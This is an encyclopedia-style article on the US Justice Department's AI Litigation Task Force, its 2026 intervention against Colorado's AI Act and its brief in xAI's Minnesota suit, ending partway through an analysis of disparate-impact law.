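# The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force in court: its 2026 challenges to state AI laws

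## The executive order and the task force it created

The AI Litigation Task Force is a group within the United States Department of Justice created to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026, as President Donald Trump had directed in Executive Order 14365, signed four weeks earlier. Trump's stated aim was to have a single, light set of national rules for AI companies instead of fifty different state ones. Congress had not enacted such rules, and the administration turned to the courts. During 2026 the department joined one lawsuit, against Colorado, and filed a supporting brief in another, in Minnesota.

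### State laws and the failed moratorium

States began to regulate AI piecemeal before Congress did. By late 2025, some had made it a crime to generate sexual images of people without their consent, and others had limited the use of AI in political advertising or in deciding health insurance claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Colorado's SB 24-205 of 2024 (the Colorado AI Act) aimed to keep AI systems from discriminating in housing, employment and education. California had gone furthest, with laws that require companies to disclose information about their training data and provide means of detecting AI-generated content, and that require the largest developers to explain how they would limit catastrophic risks.

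The main objection to these state laws is that a company selling one product nationwide may have to satisfy all of them at once. But Congress has passed no general AI statute, so if a court strikes down a state's AI law, there may be no AI-specific rule to replace it.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress twice tried to pass legislation to stop states from regulating AI. They first put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. By November, House Republicans were considering a similar measure for the annual defence bill, and Trump had called on social media for "one Federal Standard", as JURIST reported in *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Dozens of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in opposition. Opposition came from both parties. *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General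 to Preserve Local Authority*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, lists Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, among the ban's critics and notes that Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, praised its removal. The measure was dropped from the defence bill in December, and Trump signed the executive order days later.

The 99 to 1 vote was on a single ten-year ban in one budget bill, not on whether federal law should ever displace state AI rules. But it showed how far the administration was from having a statute to rely on, and its position had not improved by the following summer. Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Congress was still stalled in June while the states pressed on with narrower bills.

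### What the order directs

Trump opened the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), with three objections to state regulation: fifty different regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups; some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws regulate conduct outside their borders. His example of bias was the Colorado AI Act, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The Colorado act is the only state law the order names, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

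Section 2 makes it US policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. That policy is the standard for state laws in the rest of the order. Section 3 gave the attorney general thirty days to create the task force. Section 4 gave the secretary of commerce ninety days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws that identified "onerous" laws and those that should be referred to the task force. At a minimum, the evaluation had to identify laws that make AI models alter their truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers, or the businesses that use their systems, to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech or another constitutional provision.

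Trump also used federal funding to put pressure on states. By the same March date, the Commerce Department had to issue a notice on the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme, a federal fund for internet access. States with listed laws would lose their share of the programme's "non-deployment" money, to the extent that federal law allows. Every agency also had to consider whether it could require states that receive its discretionary grants either not to pass a conflicting AI law or to promise not to enforce one while the grant ran. This grant provision covers laws that the task force has challenged as well as those that Commerce has listed, so a lawsuit could put a state's grants at risk before a judge had ruled on it.

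Two regulators were to produce federal standards with which state laws might conflict. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to issue a policy statement based on the argument that a state law misleads consumers if it makes a developer change a truthful output. Under that argument, the state law has to yield because federal law forbids misleading consumers and the developer cannot obey both. The later discussion of the legal grounds covers whether a court would accept this reasoning.

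Finally, two White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws. The draft may not propose to displace otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (general permitting reforms aside), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and the list leaves room for "other topics". These exemptions are in section 8 and restrict only the proposal to Congress. Nothing in section 3 forbids the task force to sue over a child-safety law, although such a suit would fit badly with the president's own list. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), by lawyers at ZwillGen, therefore describes the exemption too broadly when it says that child safety is explicitly exempt from the federal effort to preempt (displace) state law.

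### Why the order cannot void a state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land, so they override conflicting state laws. Regulations that an agency issues under authority from Congress can also override state law, but a president's policy statement alone cannot. Trump could tell federal officials what to do, but he cited no statute that empowers a president to set state AI laws aside, and section 9 of the order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". His request for legislation also suggests that he could not cancel the state laws himself. ZwillGen told its clients that state AI laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress acts.

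That leaves the courts as the quickest route, and two kinds of court action matter before a final judgment. A preliminary injunction blocks a law or an act while the judge decides the case. A stay pauses a case or the enforcement of a law without deciding which side is right. Either can keep a state law from operating for months, which may be all a company facing a compliance deadline needs.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

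Bondi met her deadline a day early with a memorandum to all employees. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) consists largely of quotations from the order. Its central clause gives the group the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the president's policy. Read literally, this rules out other work, such as prosecuting crimes committed with AI, advising agencies or drafting legislation.

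Bondi listed three grounds for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, read the matching words in the order as permission to use any other legal basis the department could come up with. The department's claim against Colorado, which rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, falls under the third ground.

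The Justice Department targets state laws that conflict with the executive order's policy of minimal burden, but a judge cannot strike down a law for that reason. The department has to show that the law breaks a rule that binds the states. A law may break no such rule even if it is costly, badly drafted and opposed by the White House.

The attorney general or a designee chairs the task force. The associate attorney general, who supervises the department's civil work, is vice chair. The other members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the deputy attorney general, the associate attorney general and the solicitor general, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. The attorney general can add other members, including from the Civil Rights Division, which Bondi did not list.

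The task force must consult four White House advisers "from time to time" about which laws to challenge: the special advisor for AI and crypto, a role David Sacks held when Trump signed the order; the president's assistants for science and technology and for economic policy; and the White House counsel. The task force only has to consult them, and the order lets the attorney general judge what is unlawful. Bondi's memorandum didn't name a state, a statute or a date for a first case. The CBS News article *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported the memorandum's contents the same day and noted that the order had opponents in both parties.

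### The Commerce Department's missing list

The order implies that Commerce would survey state laws and refer those it considered worst to the task force, which would choose among them and bring cases for judges to decide. Baker Botts described this as a sequenced process starting with Commerce, and S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) called Commerce's coming evaluation a road map for the task force. Lawyers at Jenner & Block, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, expected Commerce's list to give an early indication of how broadly the policy would apply.

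Commerce published no list by the 11 March deadline. On 6 March, the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency in charge of the broadband fund, postponed the linked guidance on $21 billion of that money, which was due on the same day as the list. The agency needed more time to read the comments it had received, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) counted three steps due on 11 March that agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced, including the Commerce evaluation and the FTC's statement. Commerce may not have carried out the evaluation at all. In *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, the law firm Proskauer wrote only that "to the extent it has been conducted" it was not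 public. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported on 22 June that Commerce had still published neither the evaluation nor the funding notice, and that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The evaluation was therefore still unpublished in late June 2026, but it is less certain that it remained so in the second half of the year.

The delay also left the FCC without a deadline, because its ninety days start only when Commerce publishes its list. The broadband penalty depends on the list too, since it applies to states whose laws Commerce has identified. The Justice Department, however, did not have to wait. Section 3 includes listed laws, "if appropriate", among those the task force can challenge, and Bondi's memorandum does not mention the list. In April the department moved against Colorado without a published evaluation from Commerce, targeting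 the one law that Trump had already singled out.

### From Bondi to Blanche

Bondi ran the department for less than three months after creating the task force. On 2 April 2026, Trump announced her departure and named her deputy, Todd Blanche, as acting attorney general (Axios, *Attorney General Pam Bondi pushed out*, 2026). The Senate confirmed Blanche, formerly Trump's personal lawyer, by 50 votes to 49 on 8 August (Durkin Richer and Mascaro, *Todd Blanche narrowly confirmed as Trump's attorney general in overnight vote*, 2026). The task force's chair belongs to the office of attorney general, so it passed to Blanche or someone he chose.

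Blanche spoke about AI regulation several times that September. On the 15th he told reporters that he did not believe regulating AI was the department's role, but that it would investigate "anybody associated with AI" who broke the criminal law, according to Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026). Later in the month, after AI agents had targeted government websites, he rejected calls for new AI laws and argued that prosecutors already had the legal tools they needed, as Bacall (2026) reported in *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*. Charles (2026) used the phrase "We don't need it" in the headline of *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*. Blanche was discussing criminal enforcement and new legislation, and he announced no change in the department's approach to state laws. His remarks are consistent with the task force's purpose,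 however, since an attorney general who thinks existing law is enough has little reason to welcome new AI statutes from the states.

### The Super Intelligence Task Force

On 5 November the Justice Department created a second AI group with a confusingly similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, under Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss. The term "Super Intelligence" came from the White House. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

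The new group deals mainly with crime. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which closely follows the department's news release, lists its concerns as foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies that use the technology for fraud. The article doesn't mention state AI laws or the older task force. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, wrote that the new body would absorb the AI Litigation Task Force under an internal memo from Blanche dated 13 October, citing the news site Nextgov. Nextgov's reporter, Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, described a group that would coordinate both civil and criminal enforcement. That remit is broad enough to include suits against states.

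A press account of an unpublished memo suggests that the older group was to become part of the newer one and continue its work there. The department's later public statements do not show whether the merger has taken place. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. The announcement identified Weiss as co-chair of the Super Intelligence Task Force and did not mention state laws. The leadership has some continuity, because Woodward holds the office that Bondi's memorandum made vice chair of the original group.

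A merger would fit poorly with Executive Order 14365, which calls for a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state laws, because the combined group would also steer prosecutions. A state is unlikely to gain anything by raising this in court. Under Section 9, the order creates no right that any party can enforce against the United States, and the department's power to bring or join a lawsuit does not depend on which task force prepared the filings.

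## What the Justice Department filed in court during 2026

By early December 2026, the Justice Department had entered two lawsuits over state AI laws, both started by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. There is no record of the department filing its own suit against a state over an AI law, although it sued states over many other matters that year. How the government enters a case determines what it can ask the judge to do and whether it can continue if the company drops the case.

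### Three ways to attack a state law

The department's most direct way to challenge a state law is to sue the state. As plaintiff, the United States chooses the law to challenge, the court and the claims. It can ask the court to declare the law invalid and issue an injunction against enforcing it. It can also name the state itself as the defendant, which a company generally cannot do because states are immune from most private suits in federal court. That is why xAI sued the attorneys general of Colorado and Minnesota instead. A direct federal suit also doesn't depend on a private plaintiff staying in the case. The department sued two states directly over gun laws in July 2026, according to CBS News' *Justice Department sues Virginia, California over gun laws*.

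The government still needs a legal right to sue, which can be an obstacle in equal protection cases. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 1980 that the attorney general cannot sue over violations of the Fourteenth Amendment unless Congress has authorised the suit. That ruling does not bind judges in Colorado, but a state could cite it against a direct federal suit.

Intervention avoids much of this difficulty. An intervenor joins an existing lawsuit as a full party with its own complaint and can appeal if it loses. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in equal protection cases about race, colour, religion, sex or national origin if he certifies that the case is of general public importance. The United States can then obtain the same relief, including a declaration and injunction, as if it had brought the case itself. This may be why the department joined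 xAI's suit against Colorado instead of filing its own, though it gave no such reason when it announced the move.

In Colorado, the department asked for a declaration and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The injunction would stop the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, from enforcing the act, according to FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*.

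An intervenor may be able to continue a case after the private plaintiff settles or withdraws. The Supreme Court held in *Diamond v. Charles* (1986) that an intervenor can continue alone if its own stake in the dispute would be enough to support a federal case. The department could therefore in principle have continued against Colorado without xAI, provided it showed such a stake and the dispute was still live.

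A statement of interest gives the government much less power than being a party to the case. Section 517 of title 28 of the US Code lets the attorney general send a Justice Department lawyer to attend to the interests of the United States in any pending case. The lawyer can tell the judge how the government reads the law, but because the government does not become a party, it cannot obtain an injunction or appeal, and it cannot keep the case going if the company drops its suit. A friend-of-the-court brief, which is more common in appeals, has the same limits.

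The department also files statements of interest in AI cases that do not involve state law, and these should not be counted as challenges to state AI laws. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, it urged the court to treat training models on copyrighted text as a "highly transformative fair use", according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

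### The two filings

The department moved to intervene in xAI's Colorado lawsuit fifteen days after xAI filed it. It argued that the Colorado AI Act compels developers to discriminate and also permits them to discriminate for the sake of diversity, according to the law firm client alert *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). In Minnesota, the department took no position on whether the judge should block the state's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the judge declined to block it.

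| Date in 2026 | Case | Form | State law | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | xAI v. Weiser, federal court in Colorado | Intervention | Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Equal protection | No ruling on the merits; Colorado repealed the law before it took effect |
| 18 August | X.AI v. Ellison, federal court in Minnesota | Statement of interest | HF 1606, a ban on AI tools that "nudify" or sexually alter images | The law reaches further than federal law and could burden the AI industry | Judge denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 September; the law stayed in force |

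No later filing against a state AI law had come to light by early December, which leaves the total at two. A brief is more likely to have been missed than a lawsuit, because a federal suit against a state rarely goes unnoticed. *Cases*, the Progressive State Leaders Committee's tracker of litigation between state attorneys general and the Trump administration, includes a federal suit against California over voter rolls in its entries for the second half of October, but no dispute over an AI law. The tracker does not set out to list briefs filed in companies' lawsuits.

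There is no known federal brief in the appeal over California's AB 2013, which xAI, now renamed SpaceXAI, is challenging. The case was an obvious opportunity for one, because the department supported the same company in Colorado and Minnesota, and the law is a disclosure rule of the kind that the executive order singles out. It requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling for the company could undermine transparency laws well beyond California.

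There is also no known federal filing against the most prominent state laws on developers of advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws address catastrophic risk and apply to the largest AI companies. The two laws that the department challenged in the task force's first year deal with discrimination and sexual imagery.

### Whether the Colorado case was the task force's work

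The US Department of Justice announced the Colorado intervention in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), which mentions neither the task force nor Executive Order 14365. The announcement quotes Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, and Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division. Of the two divisions, only Shumate's was on Bondi's list of task force members. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, the department did not immediately respond when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work.

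In her statement, Dhillon objected to laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and did not mention a national AI policy. Her division works on equal protection, so it could have taken an interest in a law about discrimination without an AI task force.

Shumate's statement is the best evidence on the other side. He complained of laws that "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias", which repeats Trump's objections in the executive order almost word for word. He also spoke of a threat to "national and economic security", a phrase Bondi had quoted from Trump in her memorandum. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly argued on social media that the law should not require models to "alter truthful output" to comply with DEI. The order uses nearly the same test to identify onerous state laws.

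Dhillon's involvement does not rule out a role for the task force either, since the attorney general could have added her division to it. Neither Bondi nor Blanche is known to have announced this, but they were not required to.

Journalists and lawyers linked the case to the president's order. Whitford (2026), in *US DOJ targets Colorado after Trump urges state AI law crackdown*, called it the department's "first concrete step" after Trump's directive. Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), said it appeared to be the government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. Both descriptions concern timing and do not establish who in the department chose the case or wrote the complaint.

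On 14 June, seven weeks after the intervention, Levy reported for the Associated Press that the White House had "given no indication" that it had gone to court against a state's AI law to enforce the order. This does not necessarily contradict the Colorado filing, because joining a company's lawsuit is not quite the same as taking a state to court, and Levy was describing what the White House had indicated, not everything the Justice Department had done. He may also have overlooked the case. His report is therefore weak evidence that the intervention was unrelated to the order, though it does suggest that the White House was not publicly presenting Colorado as an example of enforcement.

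Whether a case run by the Civil Rights Division counts as a task force challenge could affect a state's federal funding, because the grant conditions that Trump told agencies to consider extend to laws the task force has challenged. A state could argue that such a case does not count. Colorado has little reason to argue this about a law it has repealed, but another state might need to.

On balance, the Colorado intervention carried out the executive order, whether or not the task force prepared it. The department attacked the only state law that Trump had named, in language close to his, and the head of a division that belongs to the task force spoke for the filing. No record shows whether the task force ever met to discuss Colorado. The Minnesota brief is easier to attribute to the task force. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the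 brief invokes the order, and Associate Attorney General Woodward, whose office holds the task force's vice chairmanship, signed it.

### The comparison with in-state tuition

The department was much more aggressive towards states that let immigrants without legal status pay in-state tuition. It filed its first such suit in June 2025, against Texas. Its suit against Maryland was the 13th, according to the department's *The Department of Justice Sues Maryland*. Four complaints on 27 August 2026, against New Mexico, Arizona, Oregon and Washington, brought the total to 21, according to The College Fix's *Justice Department challenges 21 states for offering in-state tuition to illegal immigrants*. In September the department sued the District of Columbia and three more states, and its suits had by then targeted more than two dozen state laws, according to Law360's *DOJ Sues DC, 3 More States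 Over Immigrant In-State Tuition*.

The tuition campaign began six months before the executive order on AI, so the totals cover different periods. But from late August to the end of September 2026 alone, the department filed its own lawsuit against each of eight jurisdictions over tuition, four times the number of AI filings it made all year.

On 3 December, the Department of Justice announced a second suit against Illinois, this time over an amended version of the state's tuition law. Colorado replaced its AI law, but the department is not known to have sued separately over the replacement.

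A shortage of willing officials cannot explain the gap. Woodward, who signed the Minnesota brief, and Shumate, who spoke for the Colorado intervention, both promoted a tuition suit in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Complaint Challenging New Jersey Laws*. There is no public evidence on whether their staffs had enough lawyers with AI experience.

### Why there were so few AI cases

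The department is not known to have explained the difference. Several of the facts that might explain it are well documented, but any account of the department's motives based on them is an inference.

The clearest difference is that Congress has legislated on tuition. The department's suit against Virginia cites the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996, which restricts the university benefits that states can give to immigrants without legal status, as Virginia Business reported. The complaint accused Virginia of trying to evade "express preemption", meaning that Congress had explicitly displaced state law, according to Axios' *DOJ says Virginia's in-state tuition for undocumented students violates federal law* (2025). In its first Illinois suit, the department likewise alleged that federal law "explicitly overrides" the state's tuition benefits, according to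 Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Sues Illinois for Offering Migrants In-State Tuition Aid* (2025).

Congress has passed no such provision for AI. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act, through which Congress created uniform national rules. The lack of a similar statute on AI presumably discouraged the department from suing, since its lawyers would have lacked their most useful argument. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the equal protection claim against Colorado did not need such a statute, and Blanche appealed to the Second Amendment when the department sued over gun laws.

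A tuition complaint is also easy to reuse. Bondi called the Virginia case "a simple matter of federal law", and Shumate used the same words about New Jersey, followed by almost the same sentence about benefits for citizens. State AI laws have much less in common, so the department would have to build a new case nearly every time. An argument against Colorado's discrimination rules would do little against a California law on training data or an Illinois law on catastrophic risk. This variety probably affected the department's choices, although that is an inference.

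Early success may have encouraged the tuition campaign as well. Texas abandoned a 24-year-old law within hours of the first suit, K-12 Dive reported. In Oklahoma the state and the department jointly asked a judge to declare the state's tuition rules invalid. He did so in August 2025, permanently barring their enforcement for immigrants without legal status, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Protecting American Communities from Criminal Aliens*. The department could point to these quick wins when it sued the next state, although neither Texas nor Oklahoma had wanted to fight. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did want to fight, and most of the 21 cases that The College Fix counted were still going on.

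Another possible cause is that the Commerce Department has not published its list of onerous laws, since JD Supra's article treats a referral from Commerce as the first step towards a lawsuit. But the Justice Department went ahead in Colorado without a published list, so at most its absence left the task force without a ready-made list of laws to challenge.

The White House may also have preferred to wait for Congress. Levy reported in June that the White House had said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, and that it was "eager to work with partners" on federal legislation. The promise about consumers evidently did not constrain the department much, since the Colorado AI Act is titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence". If taken seriously, the promise would rule out challenges to many AI laws. The wish for legislation more plausibly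 held the department back, because a defeat in court could weaken the administration's case that states are exceeding their powers. No official is known to have given that reason.

Disagreement within the administration is a weaker explanation for why the department filed so little in the spring. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" that the new Super Intelligence Force would have to reconcile. Her report, written in October about AI policy in general, is evidence of a split by then, but it does not connect the split to lawsuits against states or show that it affected filings in the spring.

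Colorado repealed its AI Act in May, the month after the department intervened, so the department lost its most obvious target. It may not have had a second case ready. The administration still used the law as an example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned it.

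## The equal protection claim against Colorado's AI Act

The Justice Department argued that the Colorado AI Act, which was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating, forced companies to discriminate. It based this claim on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". The strength of the argument depends largely on what the Act would have required companies to do.

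### How the act would have worked

The duties fell on developers and deployers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a developer was anyone doing business in Colorado who built an AI system or made certain deliberate changes to one. A deployer was anyone doing business there who used a "high-risk" system. A software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants would be a developer, and an employer that uses the program would be a deployer.

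A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material effect on whether a Colorado resident obtained education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. "Substantial factor" included any AI-generated content about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. Spreadsheets, spam filters and ordinary chatbots were not high-risk unless they made such a decision or were a substantial factor in it. Even if a system was not high-risk, a company that used it to deal directly with consumers had to tell them that it was AI, unless this was obvious.

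xAI argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its Grok model was high-risk because customers rely on it for such decisions. xAI's consumer terms prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions", but its business terms do not expressly prohibit them.

Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected trait. A developer had to guard only against risks from the uses it intended and had contracted for.

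Many of the other requirements concerned documentation and disclosure. Developers had to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limits, and an account of how they had tested for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it. They also had to publish a statement on how they managed that risk. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and its known customers.

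Deployers needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment for each high-risk system or group of comparable systems. They had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial change. They also had to tell people before a decision that AI would play a part in it. Anyone who got an unfavourable decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees did not need the programme or the assessments, under certain conditions. Banks and credit unions counted as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules on their use of AI.

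Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and xAI put the penalty at $20,000 per violation. If a company met the act's requirements and any rules the attorney general issued, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, although he could rebut the presumption with evidence. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation itself while following a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

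The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted the use of a system solely to test for and prevent discrimination. It also exempted use for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Both xAI and the government challenged this second exemption.

The Colorado General Assembly had delayed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026. In May, before any company had to comply, it replaced the act with *The Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*.

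### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that leads to worse outcomes for one group, even if no one intended it.

The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The Court held that they violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. An employer can defend a practice its business needs, but it may still lose if it refuses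 an equally good alternative that does less harm to the affected group.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a written test for police recruits, the Supreme Court held that disparate impact, meaning unequal results, does not by itself violate equal protection and that a challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. Legislatures may go further and prohibit disparate impact by statute. In its case against Colorado, the government claims that such a law can itself violate the Constitution, because companies will comply with it by treating people differently.

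This view predates the challenges to state AI laws. In April 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told the attorney general to look for constitutional defects in state laws that impose it. The order gave the Civil Rights Division its own reason to challenge the Colorado AI Act.

### xAI's six claims

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its complaint contains six claims: that the act's discrimination rules dictate what Grok may express; that its disclosure rules compel speech; that it regulates business outside Colorado; that it burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state; that its terms are too vague to follow; and that it denies equal protection. The equal protection claim concentrates on the diversity exemption. xAI argued that it could keep Grok "truth-seeking" and risk liability for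 any disparate impact, or build a system devoted to diversity and be safe.

### The government's argument

The department's own complaint took up only the equal protection claim. Its argument that the act both compels and permits discrimination has four steps:

1. The act makes companies answer for unequal outcomes, even unintended ones.
2. A company can avoid liability only by adjusting its system with race, sex or another protected trait in view.
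3. Colorado therefore compels companies to discriminate.
4. The diversity exemption openly permits discrimination that the state approves of.

The US Department of Justice objected to liability for unintended impact and to the exemption when it announced the case. Its complaint links the two objections most clearly in a passage reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department wrote that deployers must watch a system's real-world results, judge the risk of unlawful treatment and correct the system while it is in use, all before any court has found anything unlawful. It argued that because disparities will "inevitably" appear, deployers that fear liability will adjust their systems to remove them, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

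The passage is about deployers. xAI told the court that it was not a deployer and that its suit concerned only the developers' duties, so the government's complaint covered a part of the act that xAI had not challenged. Deployers were also the companies most likely to have actual results broken down by race or sex.

If a judge accepted that the act classifies people by race, strict scrutiny would apply, and Colorado would have to prove that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. States rarely pass this test. Without such a classification or a discriminatory purpose, the act would need only a rational basis, which is easy to show. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether strict scrutiny applies.

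### An example with numbers

Suppose a mortgage company outside the banking exemption uses an AI model to approve loans. It approves 60 of 100 applications from group A and 42 of 100 from group B, so group B's approval rate is 70% of group A's. Since 1978, federal employment guidelines have treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. That rule of thumb does not govern mortgages, and the Colorado AI Act set no threshold, but the rule suggests that a gap this large could attract attention.

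The government predicts that the company will try to approve equal numbers of applicants from each group. It could lower the required credit score for group B alone until it approves 60 people there too. If it has money for only 102 loans, it could give 51 to each group. Nine applicants from group A who would have received loans under the original model would then be denied them because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

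A defender of the act would expect the company to look for the cause. Suppose it finds that the model marks down anyone who has moved house in the past two years, and that a recent move doesn't help predict who will default. That factor alone accounts for 10 of the 58 rejections in group B and 3 of the 40 in group A. Without it, the model approves 63 people from group A and 52 from group B.

| Company's response | Group A approved | Group B approved | Standard for applicants |
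|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | 60 | 42 | Same for everyone |
| Lower the required score for group B | 60 | 60 | Depends on group |
| Split 102 loans equally | 51 | 51 | Depends on group |
| Drop the house-move factor | 63 | 52 | Same for everyone |

Group B's rate is now about 83% of group A's. If the remaining gap comes from income and debt, which do predict default, the defender would say the company can record its findings and stop there.

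The example favors the defender because the factor was useless, so the company loses nothing by dropping it. The government's prediction is much more plausible if dropping the factor would raise defaults from three loans in a hundred to four. Ordinary disparate-impact law might let the company keep the factor as a business need, but a cautious company might drop it anyway to avoid an investigation. It would then be lending less accurately because of the racial make-up of its results.

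### Whether the act punished unequal outcomes

Colorado has not defended the act in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated in mid-November 2026, lists no answer from Attorney General Weiser. Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* reported that Weiser's office declined to comment on the intervention. Arguments for the act therefore have to come from its text and earlier rulings.

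The definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, not every difference in results. This most naturally means that another law must already prohibit the impact. On that reading, the act added precautions against existing kinds of discrimination without creating a new kind.

For mortgages, the existing law includes the Fair Housing Act. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas group had argued that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion set limits on such claims. Plaintiffs who point to a statistical gap must also identify the policy that caused it, and defendants can justify the policy by showing that it serves a valid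 interest. Without such limits, Kennedy warned, organisations might adopt numerical quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

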